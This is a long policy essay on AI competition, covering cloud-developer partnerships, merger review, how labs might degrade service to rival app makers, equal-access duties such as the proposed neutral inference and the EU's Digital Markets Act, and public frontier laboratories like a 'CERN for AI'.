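Some of the most important deals in AI have been partnerships rather than ordinary mergers. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic.

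FTC staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue. Some also had a right to be consulted on decisions or a degree of exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The report did not accuse anybody of breaking the law, but staff worried that such terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, and harder for the developers in these partnerships to switch cloud providers. The partnerships could also give cloud companies confidential information about developers they compete with.

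Since then the exclusivity has weakened, while the spending commitments have grown. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within days OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. A developer with several suppliers depends less on any one of them, but it still has to earn enough to meet all its commitments. Those commitments also leave less business for a new cloud company to compete for.

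Merger control has had trouble with these arrangements. Britain's competition authority spent 15 months on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but not enough control for the partnership to qualify for merger review. Seven European authorities asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's hiring deal with Inflection, but they withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment.

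Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq, a chip start-up, paying $20 billion to license its technology and hire its top executives. The Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid a merger review. If so, the law has a gap, and officials could close much of it by treating the transfer of a company's key staff and technology as a purchase. British officials treated the Inflection deal that way in 2024, though they then cleared it.

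According to Bologa, the FTC is also reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses basic processor designs to many chipmakers. Arm has begun to compete in data-centre chips, so even without a merger it now has a reason to foreclose rivals by offering its customers worse terms or withholding its newest designs.

### Who pays for market power?

Antitrust cases usually focus on buyers, but Susan Athey of Stanford and Fiona Scott Morton of Yale argue that market power in AI could hurt workers too. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, which Bologa quotes, they write that market power "leads to a double harm", lowering the wages of displaced workers while raising the price of AI. They also say it "limits entry and variety".

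A hypothetical insurer pays 100 clerks $50,000 each, or $5 million a year. An AI system that can do the same work costs $1 million a year to run. If several companies sell such systems, competition pushes the price down towards $1 million. A single seller could charge $4.9 million, and the insurer would still save money by switching.

The clerks lose their jobs whether AI is cheap or expensive, but their next jobs may pay more if it is cheap. Cheap AI makes it easier to start new businesses, which compete to hire people. Suppose the clerks find work at $42,000 if AI is cheap and $38,000 if it is expensive.

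| Per year | Several AI sellers | One AI seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI system | $1 million | $4.9 million |
| Saving for the insurer and its customers | $4 million | $0.1 million |
| Clerks' lost wages | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Net effect on everyone except the seller | +$3.2 million | −$1.1 million |
| Seller's profit | about zero | $3.9 million |

When sellers compete, the insurer's customers gain enough that a government could tax part of the saving, compensate the clerks in full and still leave everyone better off. Nearly all the gain goes to the seller's shareholders if there is only one seller.

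This result assumes that the insurer has no good alternative to the single seller, that the clerks can't find equally well-paid work, and that the seller prices the system just below the $5 million cost of the clerks. At a higher price, the insurer would keep the clerks. In a real economy with many employers, a high price would deter some employers from using AI at all, so market power could also protect some jobs for a while.

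The AI market in 2026 doesn't look much like the right-hand column, since flagship prices have been falling and open-weight models compete for routine work. Athey and Scott Morton's argument is therefore a better reason to prevent a monopoly than to break up today's developers. It also gives labour ministries a reason to care about merger cases, in which they rarely take part.

### Blocking deals and attaching conditions

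The easiest time to act is before a merger, when the companies are still separate. Blocking the Hugging Face deal would keep the dominant chipmaker from controlling an important website. But Hugging Face's owners evidently want to sell, and the next bidder might be Google, Amazon or Microsoft, each of which has its own chips and cloud to promote.

Officials could instead approve the purchase on condition that the site stays interoperable, meaning that it works equally well with competing products. They could require Nvidia to give other chipmakers the same technical information and the same time to prepare for a new release, and bar it from sharing download data with its chip designers. Such conditions preserve whatever benefits the merger brings, and an independent engineer could test some of them by running the same models on different chips. But officials would have to supervise Nvidia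 for years, and it would always know more about its software than the people checking it.

Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division until early 2026, worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI through lower prices, "preferential access to compute" or technical integration. Officials can challenge this as monopolisation, but only after showing that the provider has a monopoly, and the largest cloud company has well under half the market.

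### Breaking companies up

A court can order a company that has broken the law to sell part of its business, which is called divestiture. The classic example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. The government sued it in 1974, and it gave up its local telephone companies ten years later.

The mildest version for AI would make companies sell their stakes in rivals. If a company owns 15% of a competitor, every dollar of profit it takes from that competitor costs it 15 cents, so it has slightly less reason to compete. In 2024 the Justice Department asked the judge in its case against Google's search monopoly to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped the request the following March because it feared unintended consequences. Anthropic needed the money, and a forced sale could have weakened one of Google's main competitors. This objection is weaker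 now that Anthropic has many other investors.

Splitting a frontier developer in two would be much harder. Both halves could have a complete copy of the model weights, but chips and researchers are not easy to divide, and the best researchers might leave for a third company. Each half would have perhaps half the computing power, at a time when the cost of staying at the frontier is rising quickly.

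Structural separation would go further than divestiture, because it would apply to every company in the industry, whether or not it had broken the law. Congress imposed it on the railroads in 1906, when it barred them from carrying most goods they produced, so that they couldn't favour their own coal over a competitor's. AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, have both called for a similar separation between cloud computing and AI. Google would then have to choose between its cloud business and Google DeepMind.

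Separating cloud businesses from model development would remove a conflict of interest that conduct rules can only manage. A cloud company with no models of its own has no reason to delay AI developers' access to computing power. But separation would also sacrifice economies of scope, the savings a company makes by doing two related things together. Google, for example, designs chips and models together, and its other businesses can cover DeepMind's losses.

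In the earlier example, a market's $100 billion margin supports five developers at a cost of $20 billion each. If separation raised that cost to $26 billion, because developers lost cheap chips and owners willing to wait for returns, the market could support only three (100 / 26 ≈ 3.8). A rule meant to spread control could therefore reduce the number of developers. No one knows how large the real increase would be. Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed at the frontier without belonging to a cloud company, which suggests that common ownership isn't essential, although both have taken a great deal of money from cloud companies.

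### Slow cases and changing markets

Antitrust cases about past conduct take a very long time. The European Commission fined Google in 2018 over how it licensed Android, its phone software, and the EU's highest court rejected Google's final appeal in July 2026, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-2 when the Commission issued the fine. Google had to change its contracts while it appealed, so the case had some effect before 2026, but an AI company could gain or lose a market in far less than eight years.

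The American search case against Google took almost five years from lawsuit to remedy. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell Chrome and instead ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He was cautious partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines since the trial.

The FTC's case against Meta failed because the market had changed. The agency sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that Meta had a monopoly in services for keeping up with friends and family. In November 2025 a judge ruled that Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube, and had no monopoly in this wider market. A case against an AI developer would face the same difficulty. Officials might define the market as models that can find serious flaws in software, where one company could have 100% of sales when they sued. By the trial, several other companies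 would probably sell a model just as good.

Merger reviews are much faster (the Run:ai review took five weeks), and officials can use them before a company's position becomes entrenched. The present rivalry among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is a strong argument against breaking any of them up, and equally against letting any of them merge or come under another's control.

An AI crash would test merger policy. Under American law, companies can defend an otherwise illegal merger by showing that the company being bought is about to fail, can't reorganise in bankruptcy, and has tried and failed to find a buyer that would harm competition less. A bankrupt frontier developer would lose its researchers within weeks. If only Google or Microsoft could pay for its chips, officials would have to decide quickly whether to approve the purchase or let the developer shut down.

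## Could AI providers be required to serve everyone on equal terms?

US companies can generally choose their customers, but legislators have long limited this freedom for railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers because people can't easily do without these services and often have only one supplier. Similar rules would let AI developers keep their models and profits but stop them from turning customers away for commercial reasons.

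### The utility model

A utility must serve anyone who asks and can pay. Under a non-discrimination duty, it must also offer comparable customers comparable terms. Traditionally, it had to charge the prices it filed in a public document, the tariff, which prevented secret discounts for favoured customers. Without rules on price, a company could obey the duty to serve and still quote its rivals a price they couldn't afford.

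Some regulators also set the price. The usual method adds up a company's costs and allows a return on its investment:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × value of assets)

An electricity company with running costs of $12 billion, depreciation of $8 billion and assets worth $40 billion could collect $24 billion a year if the regulator allowed a 10% return on those assets. Dividing that sum by expected sales gives the price.

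In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) show how parts of this model could apply to most of the AI supply chain. Chip designers would treat customers equally during shortages, cloud companies would serve every customer at uniform public prices, and developers would open their APIs to app makers on equal terms. Narechania and Sitaraman reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the structure of the supply chain is fairly stable. Their argument is convincing for chips and cloud computing, where the same companies have led for years, but less so for models, since xAI caught up with the leaders in 17 months.

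Narechania and Sitaraman consider structural separation easier to enforce than a duty to serve everyone on equal terms, if the aim is to stop a company from favouring its own products. A regulator can easily see whether a cloud company owns a model developer. It is much harder to see whether the company serves that developer's competitors slightly worse, and those competitors may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. Separation isn't a full substitute, though, because an independent cloud company could still refuse customers or overcharge some of them.

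In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), argues that regulators should control how powerful companies behave rather than the technology itself. He bases his proposal on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which made local telephone monopolies open their networks to competitors. Companies would first have to offer compute, models and distribution on "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms", subject to security and safety protections. Safety audits and consumer protection would follow. Wheeler says this second step is impossible without open access, which seems too strong, since outside testers can examine a model that isn't on sale.

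His history of the Act is also rather discouraging. The FCC took more than 100 actions to carry it out, yet he writes that "scale won". AT&T largely reassembled itself, and a couple of companies bought up most local cable operators. A duty to share a network can help new competitors get started, but it won't prevent them from merging later.

Wheeler also draws on open-internet rules, which stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), he recalls that Google and Facebook grew up on open networks and then built closed systems of their own. He fears AI developers will do the same with their APIs. When OpenAI changed how apps connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of them needed costly migrations. A modest utility rule could help by requiring developers to give, say, a year's notice before retiring a model.

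As evidence of lock-in, Wheeler cites a finding that closed models have about 80% of usage. But heavy use of open-weight models on OpenRouter suggests at least some customers can switch easily.

The open-internet rules also show how easily such duties can be undone. Wheeler's FCC adopted strong rules in 2015, his successors repealed them in 2017, and in January 2025 a court struck down an attempt to restore them. The European Union put its rules in legislation, and they have lasted a decade. An American duty for AI would probably need a clear act of Congress to last as long.

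### Why a lab might serve its rivals badly

Suppose a lab sells its model to the makers of coding apps and also sells its own coding app, so that its customers are also its competitors. The lab could put these competitors at a disadvantage without changing its prices by answering their requests a little more slowly, limiting how many they can send, or giving its own app each new feature two months early. Refusing to supply them would be easier to notice and would cost the lab all their fees.

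Whether a lab profits from degrading its service to a rival depends on where the rival's users go. Suppose the lab earns $10 a month in API profit from each user of the rival's app and $30 a month from each user of its own. If it degrades the service and 60% of the rival's users leave, it loses 0.6 × $10 = $6 a month for each of the rival's original users.

| Share of original users who move to the lab's app | Gain | Loss | Net |
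|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $12.00 | $6.00 | +$6.00 |
| 20% | $6.00 | $6.00 | zero |
| 15% | $4.50 | $6.00 | −$1.50 |

A user is worth three times as much to the lab on its own app as on a competitor's app that uses its model. Sabotaging the competitor is therefore profitable if more than a third of the users who leave move to the lab's app, but the lab loses money if more than two-thirds choose apps that run on other companies' models. Making it easier to switch models makes sabotage less attractive. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API across providers, similar to the rules that let telephone customers keep their numbers when they change companies.

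A price cap could strengthen the lab's incentive to degrade its API service. If a regulator halved the API profit to $5, degrading service would lose the lab only $3 per original user, and would be profitable even if only 15% of users moved to the lab's own app. Regulators who control the price would therefore have to police quality too.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this reasoning into a formal model. Inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests. An app's quality depends partly on the inference it buys and partly on its maker's own effort, and the lab chooses how well to serve its own app and everyone else's. It gives its own app better service if:

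α × m × sᵤ × [(1 − sᵤ) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How much of an app's quality depends on inference, from 0 to 1 |
| m | The lab's profit margin on its own app |
| sᵤ | The market share of the lab's app |
| s | The market share of each rival app |
| p | The price of API access |
| ρ | The probability that a rival enters the market using the lab's API |
| η | How strongly that probability responds to the quality of service |
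| q | The quality of service that rivals get, from 0 to 1 |

The left side is what the lab gains by making its own app better than the others. The right side is the API revenue it loses when poor service drives app makers away. The lab therefore has more reason to discriminate when its own app is very profitable, and less when API access is expensive or app makers leave readily. The gap in quality between the lab's app and rival apps equals the difference between the two sides divided by a cost factor, which Besanson sets at 1.

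Besanson then ranks the leading companies, using data from April 2026.

| Company and market | Implied quality gap | Risk of foreclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.27 | Highest |
| OpenAI | 0.20 | Elevated |
| Microsoft | No figure | High capacity, but restrained in practice because it also offers Anthropic's models |
| Anthropic, consumer app | About 0.02 | Low, because most revenue comes from businesses and the API |
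| Anthropic, coding tools | No figure | Elevated |
| Anthropic, restricted security model | No figure | Restricted access, with safety conditions met |

Besanson calibrated these figures rather than estimating them from data, chose several inputs by judgement, and says nobody had systematically measured the real gaps. An estimate that discrimination costs society $35 billion to $95 billion a year depends mainly on an assumed loss of $8 to $25 per user.

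A more basic problem with the ranking is that readers can't reproduce Google's gap by putting the stated values into the formula, as Besanson says they can. With α at 0.8, m at 0.4 and 20 equal rivals, the left side can't exceed 0.084, whatever Google's market share. The right side is at least 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375, so Google's gap should be at most about 0.05. The formula also leaves out the breadth of each company's products and its customers' switching costs, although both contribute to the ranking. The ranking is best read as an informed opinion about which companies have a motive to discriminate.

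The basic mechanism doesn't depend on those numbers, as the coding-app example shows. But Besanson's model has only one lab, while app makers in 2026 can choose among several. That choice should make discrimination less profitable, except against apps that depend heavily on one AI model's particular features.

### Neutral inference

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a set of duties called neutral inference. A provider would have to give similar customers the same quality of service as its own apps, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. It would have to record how its assistant chooses between outside tools and services, including any commercial relationship that influenced the choice. It would also have to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, a standard used in patent licensing, with a fast way to settle disputes.

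An auditor could test service quality by sending identical requests through the lab's own app and through its API, at the same time and from the same region. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating a difference of more than 15% that lasts a week, unless the lab has documented a good reason for it. For example, if 95% of requests through the lab's app finish within 2 seconds, 95% of comparable API customers' requests should finish within 2.3 seconds.

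This test is practical but noisy, because a company's own app may use stored answers or hidden instructions that an API customer doesn't have, and some of these are legitimate features. The allowance for noise also leaves room for abuse. If an agent makes 200 requests in a row and each takes 3 seconds, the job takes 10 minutes. A rival whose requests took 14% longer would need another 84 seconds and would have no grounds for complaint.

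Equal speed also doesn't guarantee a fair price. Suppose the lab sells its app for $20 a month, and a rival would have to pay the lab $25 in API fees for the same amount of use. The rival can't match the $20 price without losing money. A regulator would have to check whether an efficient app maker could make a profit at the lab's API prices.

These duties would apply only to companies that met certain conditions. In Besanson's later version there are four, and a company would have to meet them all:

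- Apps depend heavily on its inference (α above 0.5).
- It competes with its API customers across several kinds of product (a score above 0.5).
- Auditors have measured a quality gap above 0.1, or the company restricts a much stronger model without adequate explanation.
- Its customers would find it hard to switch (a score above 0.5).

Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four, but bases the finding of discrimination on the implied gaps. A regulator should use measured gaps instead. Google would fall below the 0.1 threshold under the formula as printed.

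Besanson scores a restricted model by multiplying its lead over the public model by the share of customers who can't use it. With a lead of 0.25 to 0.40 and 95% of customers excluded, Anthropic's first Mythos programme scored 0.24 to 0.38, above the proposed limit of 0.2. Besanson still judged it acceptable because Anthropic had published its reasons, admitted competitors, and committed to a wider release once it had the necessary safeguards. Those three conditions became a fourth duty in the proposal.

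Existing American law does little to require AI providers to serve everyone on equal terms. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a competing telephone company complained that Verizon had discriminated against competitors when handling their orders. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its network, but the Supreme Court held that antitrust law created no such duty. An AI company that served its rivals slowly would have a similar defence, and AI has no equivalent of the 1996 Act.

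### What Europe's Digital Markets Act covers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies that connect businesses with their customers. It applies only to listed kinds of service that the European Commission has designated for a particular company. The list includes cloud computing and virtual assistants but not AI models as such.

| Service | Position under the DMA | Main duties |
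|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft on 8 December 2026 | Let customers move their data and switch software services |
| Phone operating systems | Commission designated Google's Android and Apple's iOS in 2023 | Let other companies' services use the same phone features |
| Virtual assistants | On the list, but no designations as of April 2026 | None until the Commission designates one |
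| Models sold through an API | Not on the list | None |

The European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, even though both fell short of the law's numerical thresholds, The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported in June. It did so because they are the EU's two largest cloud providers and "important gateways" for business, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The companies have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they don't (Kirkwood, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, 2026). The Commission has not designated Google's cloud business.

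The designation will help AI developers who want to leave a cloud company, and the DMA also bars gatekeepers from using business customers' private data to compete with them. But the DMA's explicit duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not clouds. Amazon could still give its own model team the newest chips first. A third investigation into whether the present duties suit cloud computing is still open. The Commission could adapt those duties without a new law, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*.

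The cloud investigations began in November 2025, and the deadline for compliance is June 2027, almost 19 months later. That delay is acceptable for data centres, but AI developers replace their best models several times in such a period.

### When the assistant becomes the gatekeeper

Since mid-2026 the large AI companies have all offered personal agents, which can shop, book travel and deal with other services for their users. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026), a summary of a report by the Open Markets Institute, George Colville fears that people will come to deal with most businesses through a few of these agents. The companies that own the agents could then charge sellers high commissions, favour partners and use personal data to set individual prices.

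Suppose an agent finds two equally good hotel rooms, one for $180 on a site that pays no commission and one for $190 on a site that pays 10%. If the agent recommends the more expensive room, its owner earns $19 and the user pays $10 more than necessary. The routing records that Besanson and Celani propose would reveal the commission to an auditor, but users would benefit more from seeing it themselves before they book.

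The more immediate danger is that today's gatekeepers will keep other companies' agents out. Google can connect Gemini to all its own products, including Android, Gmail and Maps (29 in all, by Colville's count), but a start-up can't connect its agent to them in the same way. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first review of the DMA, describes proceedings the Commission began in January to specify how Google must open Android to competing AI services and share search data. The Commission has also used antitrust law against Meta, which had barred other companies' assistants from WhatsApp.

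Bostoen and Krämer, in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, find the law "surprisingly well-suited" to the near-term problem. France's competition authority, which studied the sector in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, also wants the DMA applied in full and recommends that users be able to switch agents without losing much information, Forkast reported. Easier switching would be valuable because an agent that has learned someone's habits over two years is hard to leave.

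The Commission said in April that the DMA needed no amendment, though it would consider designating some AI services as virtual assistants. The Open Markets Institute called this a missed opportunity. It wants the Commission to designate the dominant assistants and consider adding foundation models to the list of services the DMA covers. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from the law and economics research centre ICLE, is more sceptical. It argues that lawmakers designed the DMA around older platforms and that the law could soon be out of date. ICLE also points to intense rivalry among assistants. While that rivalry lasts, opening phones and messaging services to every agent is more urgent than regulating the agents themselves.

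### Dangerous models and scarce chips

If developers had to give everyone equal access to a model that can find serious flaws in software, they would have to give it to criminals too. Any sensible duty must therefore let developers vet customers, as their trusted-access programmes do. Utility law can accommodate such vetting. For example, American railways must carry dangerous chemicals such as chlorine, but only for shippers who meet safety rules that apply to everyone.

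Opening up a phone has risks too, because an agent that can read messages and operate apps could do a lot of damage. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the free-market think-tank network EPICENTER, objects to the Android proceedings mainly on security grounds. The DMA already lets the owner of an operating system protect it with measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate", if the owner can justify them.

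Equal treatment is harder to handle when compute is short. Suppose a lab can answer 100 million requests an hour, but its own app and its API customers each need 60 million. If the app comes first, the API customers get 40 million and lose a third of their service. Under equal treatment, each side would get 50 million. Higher prices at busy times would discourage outside customers but not the lab itself, because whatever its own app pays stays within the company. A fair rule would therefore have to cover how much capacity each side gets as well as the price.

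Customers would then have an incentive to exaggerate their needs. The lab could base shares on past use, as long as it kept some capacity for newcomers. The lab would also need chips for training, and a regulator would struggle to judge how many. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that ordinary capacity problems could produce the same pattern, and that only careful measurements over time could distinguish the two causes.

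### Price rules and investment

Price control works best when a regulator can predict what an investment will produce. A new power station nearly always generates electricity, but a new AI model may fail. If a developer spends $10 billion on each of two models and only one succeeds, it needs $20 billion from that model to break even. A regulator who let it recover only the successful model's cost plus 10% would leave it $9 billion short. Letting the developer recover the cost of failed models too would solve that problem, but would give it less reason to avoid failures.

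Price control could deter investment, and there is little need to take that risk while competition is already bringing prices down. A rule against discrimination should deter less investment because developers could still set their own prices. It would still deter some, because profits from developers' own apps help pay for training. Besanson argues for tolerating small differences in service for this reason and suggests a margin of 10% to 15%, though this figure doesn't come from the model.

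### Permitting safety tiers but not favouritism

A workable duty could allow a developer to restrict a capability only as far as a documented risk requires, and oblige it to apply the same published conditions to every applicant, including its competitors.

| Reason for treating a customer differently | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| It can't keep a dangerous model secure | Yes, with reasons and a right of appeal |
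| It buys far more than others | Yes, if anyone who buys as much gets the same discount |
| The lab is short of chips | Yes, if cuts follow a published rule that also covers the lab's own apps |
| It sells a competing app | No |
| A competitor may be about to buy it | No |
| It copies the model by training on its answers in bulk | Probably, but the lab must refuse openly |

The developer would make the first decision, because it knows the model best, but someone outside the company would have to hear appeals quickly. Windsurf had only days to replace Claude, so a ruling a year later would have been too late to help. The regulator would need the power to restore service while it considered a case, unless the developer showed a serious danger.

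Developers could still disguise commercial decisions as safety decisions. One check is whether a developer's own products follow the same rules. If the developer sells a security service built on a restricted model, a competitor with equally good safeguards should be able to build one too. Another check is whether the restriction matches the risk, which would be hard to show for OpenAI's legal tier.

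Wrongly ordering a developer to serve a customer would be more dangerous than wrongly allowing it to refuse one. If the customer then caused a disaster, the regulator and the developer would share the blame, so regulators would probably side with developers in doubtful cases. That bias is reasonable for the few most dangerous capabilities, but for everything else, a developer that wants to refuse a customer should bear the burden of proof.

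### Researchers as a protected class

Equal terms alone would not give science priority, because a cancer laboratory would get the same price and the same place in the queue as an advertising agency. But utility law allows special treatment for certain groups if the rule is public and everyone in the group benefits. Electricity companies restore power to hospitals first, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave American schools and libraries discounts on telecommunications, funded by a charge on the industry.

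A similar charge could pay for a lot of research. Besanson puts annualised revenue in early 2026 at $30 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. One percent of the combined total is $550 million a year, enough for about 229,000 subscriptions at $200 a month. That is more than twice as many places as OpenAI promised academics, and they wouldn't depend on one company's willingness to renew them. When capacity is short, developers could also reserve a small part of it for research.

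If researchers were given a discount, someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher. Universities are easy to identify, but drug companies also do research, and a broad definition would turn the discount into a subsidy for industry. The fairest test may be whether the applicant commits to publishing the results.

A rule of equal treatment would not let researchers examine a model's internals, because no ordinary customer can do so. Researchers would need a separate right of access, and protection against losing it for publishing unwelcome results. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent, since it lets researchers request data from very large online platforms and has a public authority, rather than the platform, decide whether they qualify. For AI, researchers would have to work on the developer's own computers to protect the weights.

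## Could a public laboratory or shared research facility compete at the frontier?

A researcher with a legal right of access would still study a company's model on the company's computers. Governments could instead pay for their own computers, models or whole laboratories. People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", the comparison Hassabis used for the slower path he would have preferred. Twelve European countries founded CERN, a physics laboratory, in 1954 because none could match the superpowers alone.

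The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. The label now covers very different projects. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used it. They included a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute to test models for safety, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. This account of the catalogue is second-hand, from a comment written with Claude's help under the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*.

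| Purpose | Examples | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Give researchers compute | America's National AI Research Resource, the EU's AI Factories | Chips, and a fair way to share them |
| Build open models | Switzerland's Apertus | Compute, and people who know how to train models |
| Study safety | An international safety institute | Access to companies' models |
| Train frontier models | A European frontier laboratory | All of the above, with new money every year |

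A safety institute would need the fewest chips but depend most on the companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that a joint safety project could struggle to get adequate access to models, and that it might not be worth diverting safety researchers from the frontier laboratories. A bigger budget wouldn't solve the access problem, because a developer can refuse, so a legal right to examine models would help such an institute more than a large data centre would.

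### Computing power for American researchers

The main American project, the National AI Research Resource, would give researchers computing time, data and models. A federal task force estimated in January 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, relying heavily on contributions from other agencies and companies. The CREATE AI Act would make the resource permanent. The bill expired when the 2023–24 Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025.

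Even the full version would be too small to train frontier models, though it could do a lot of scientific research. Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" cost roughly €122,500 each, including networking and buildings, so $2.6 billion would buy about 18,000 of them, with nothing left for staff or electricity. Each superchip contains two AI processors, which together would provide about 250 million processor-hours a year across the facility if they ran 80% of the time. Anthropic's protein-design experiment used up to 12,500 hours on an older chip, so the facility could run about 20,000 experiments of that size a year.

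States have smaller plans. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the University of California would host if possible. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it. New York has gone further with Empire AI, a computing centre in Buffalo for the state's universities, which has more than $400 million in public and private funding.

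The federal government can buy far bigger machines. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors that Nvidia and Oracle would build at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. That would be enough to train a highly capable model. But a national laboratory usually divides its computer among many projects, while a frontier developer can give most of its chips to a single project.

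### The blueprint for a European frontier laboratory

The most detailed proposal for a public frontier laboratory is *CERN for AI*, published in 2024 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It estimated that Europe would need about 200,000 GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. It proposed housing them on no more than five campuses joined by fast connections, because chips constantly exchange results during training and long distances slow the exchange. The researchers could work elsewhere, in a city that would attract them.

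| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

Two of the items don't quite match the stated assumptions, but the differences nearly cancel out, so the total holds. At €65,000 each, 200,000 superchips cost €13 billion. Connections add 43%, or €5.6 billion rather than €5 billion. Running 470 megawatts of equipment for three years at €0.07 per kilowatt-hour costs about €0.9 billion rather than €1.5 billion.

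*Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 sequel from the Centre for Future Generations, describes how the organisation would be designed. Representatives of member governments would sit on the board and decide strategy, while the laboratory's leaders would run it day to day. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. The founding members would be the EU, its close neighbours (including Britain and Switzerland) and Canada. Later members could join at a lower level, with access only to less sensitive work.

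Programme directors would spend three months defending their plans, then get money and unusual freedom for five to seven years. This structure comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency whose projects included the forerunner of the internet. Some programmes would fund universities and companies, while others would use in-house teams, mainly for sensitive research or training large models. At least a quarter of staff spending and compute would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable.

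The laboratory would also have two tiers of security, based on RAND's five-level scale. Most research would be open, with protection against amateurs and opportunistic hackers. Advanced models would get level 3 or 4, which should stop criminal gangs and most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies. Only level 5 is meant to withstand those agencies' top-priority attacks. A public model that could compete with the best would be an obvious target for such an attack, so the laboratory would probably need level 5 sooner than the think tank planned.

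The laboratory would publish its early models' weights. If later models became too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to approved firms, and it would run the most dangerous models itself and sell access to them. Its release policy would resemble Anthropic's or OpenAI's more closely as its models improved. Its decisions might still be fairer, because it would have less reason to keep out competitors.

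The choice of legal form is a compromise between speed and durability. The think tank prefers a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that can take public and private money, because Europe set one up for supercomputing, EuroHPC, within ten months of the proposal. A treaty like CERN's would take years, but it would be harder for the next government to abandon.

### How the plan compares with a company

No one has built the laboratory in the European plan, and its 200,000 superchips would no longer match the leading companies' computing power. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. That is more than twice the plan's 470 megawatts, and Google is only one of Anthropic's suppliers. The plan was modest even when it came out. The Centre for Future Generations noted that Google DeepMind had ordered at least 400,000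 of the same superchips, on top of millions of chips Google designed itself.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wanted Europe to run between three and ten programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical limits on what they can do, rather than copy the American companies' methods with less equipment. It suggested that success in only 10% of the programmes should be enough to justify them all. This is a good plan for a research institute, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand for competitive compute, because five equal programmes would have 40,000 superchips each, while a developer that concentrated on one promising model could use several times as many.

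### What the EU has funded

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a Paris summit in February 2025 that she had proposed a CERN for AI. The Commission's main projects since then have been computing centres. EuroHPC oversees 19 AI Factories, which offer computing power and advice to researchers and small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026). In July 2026, EuroHPC invited bids for much larger "AI Gigafactories".

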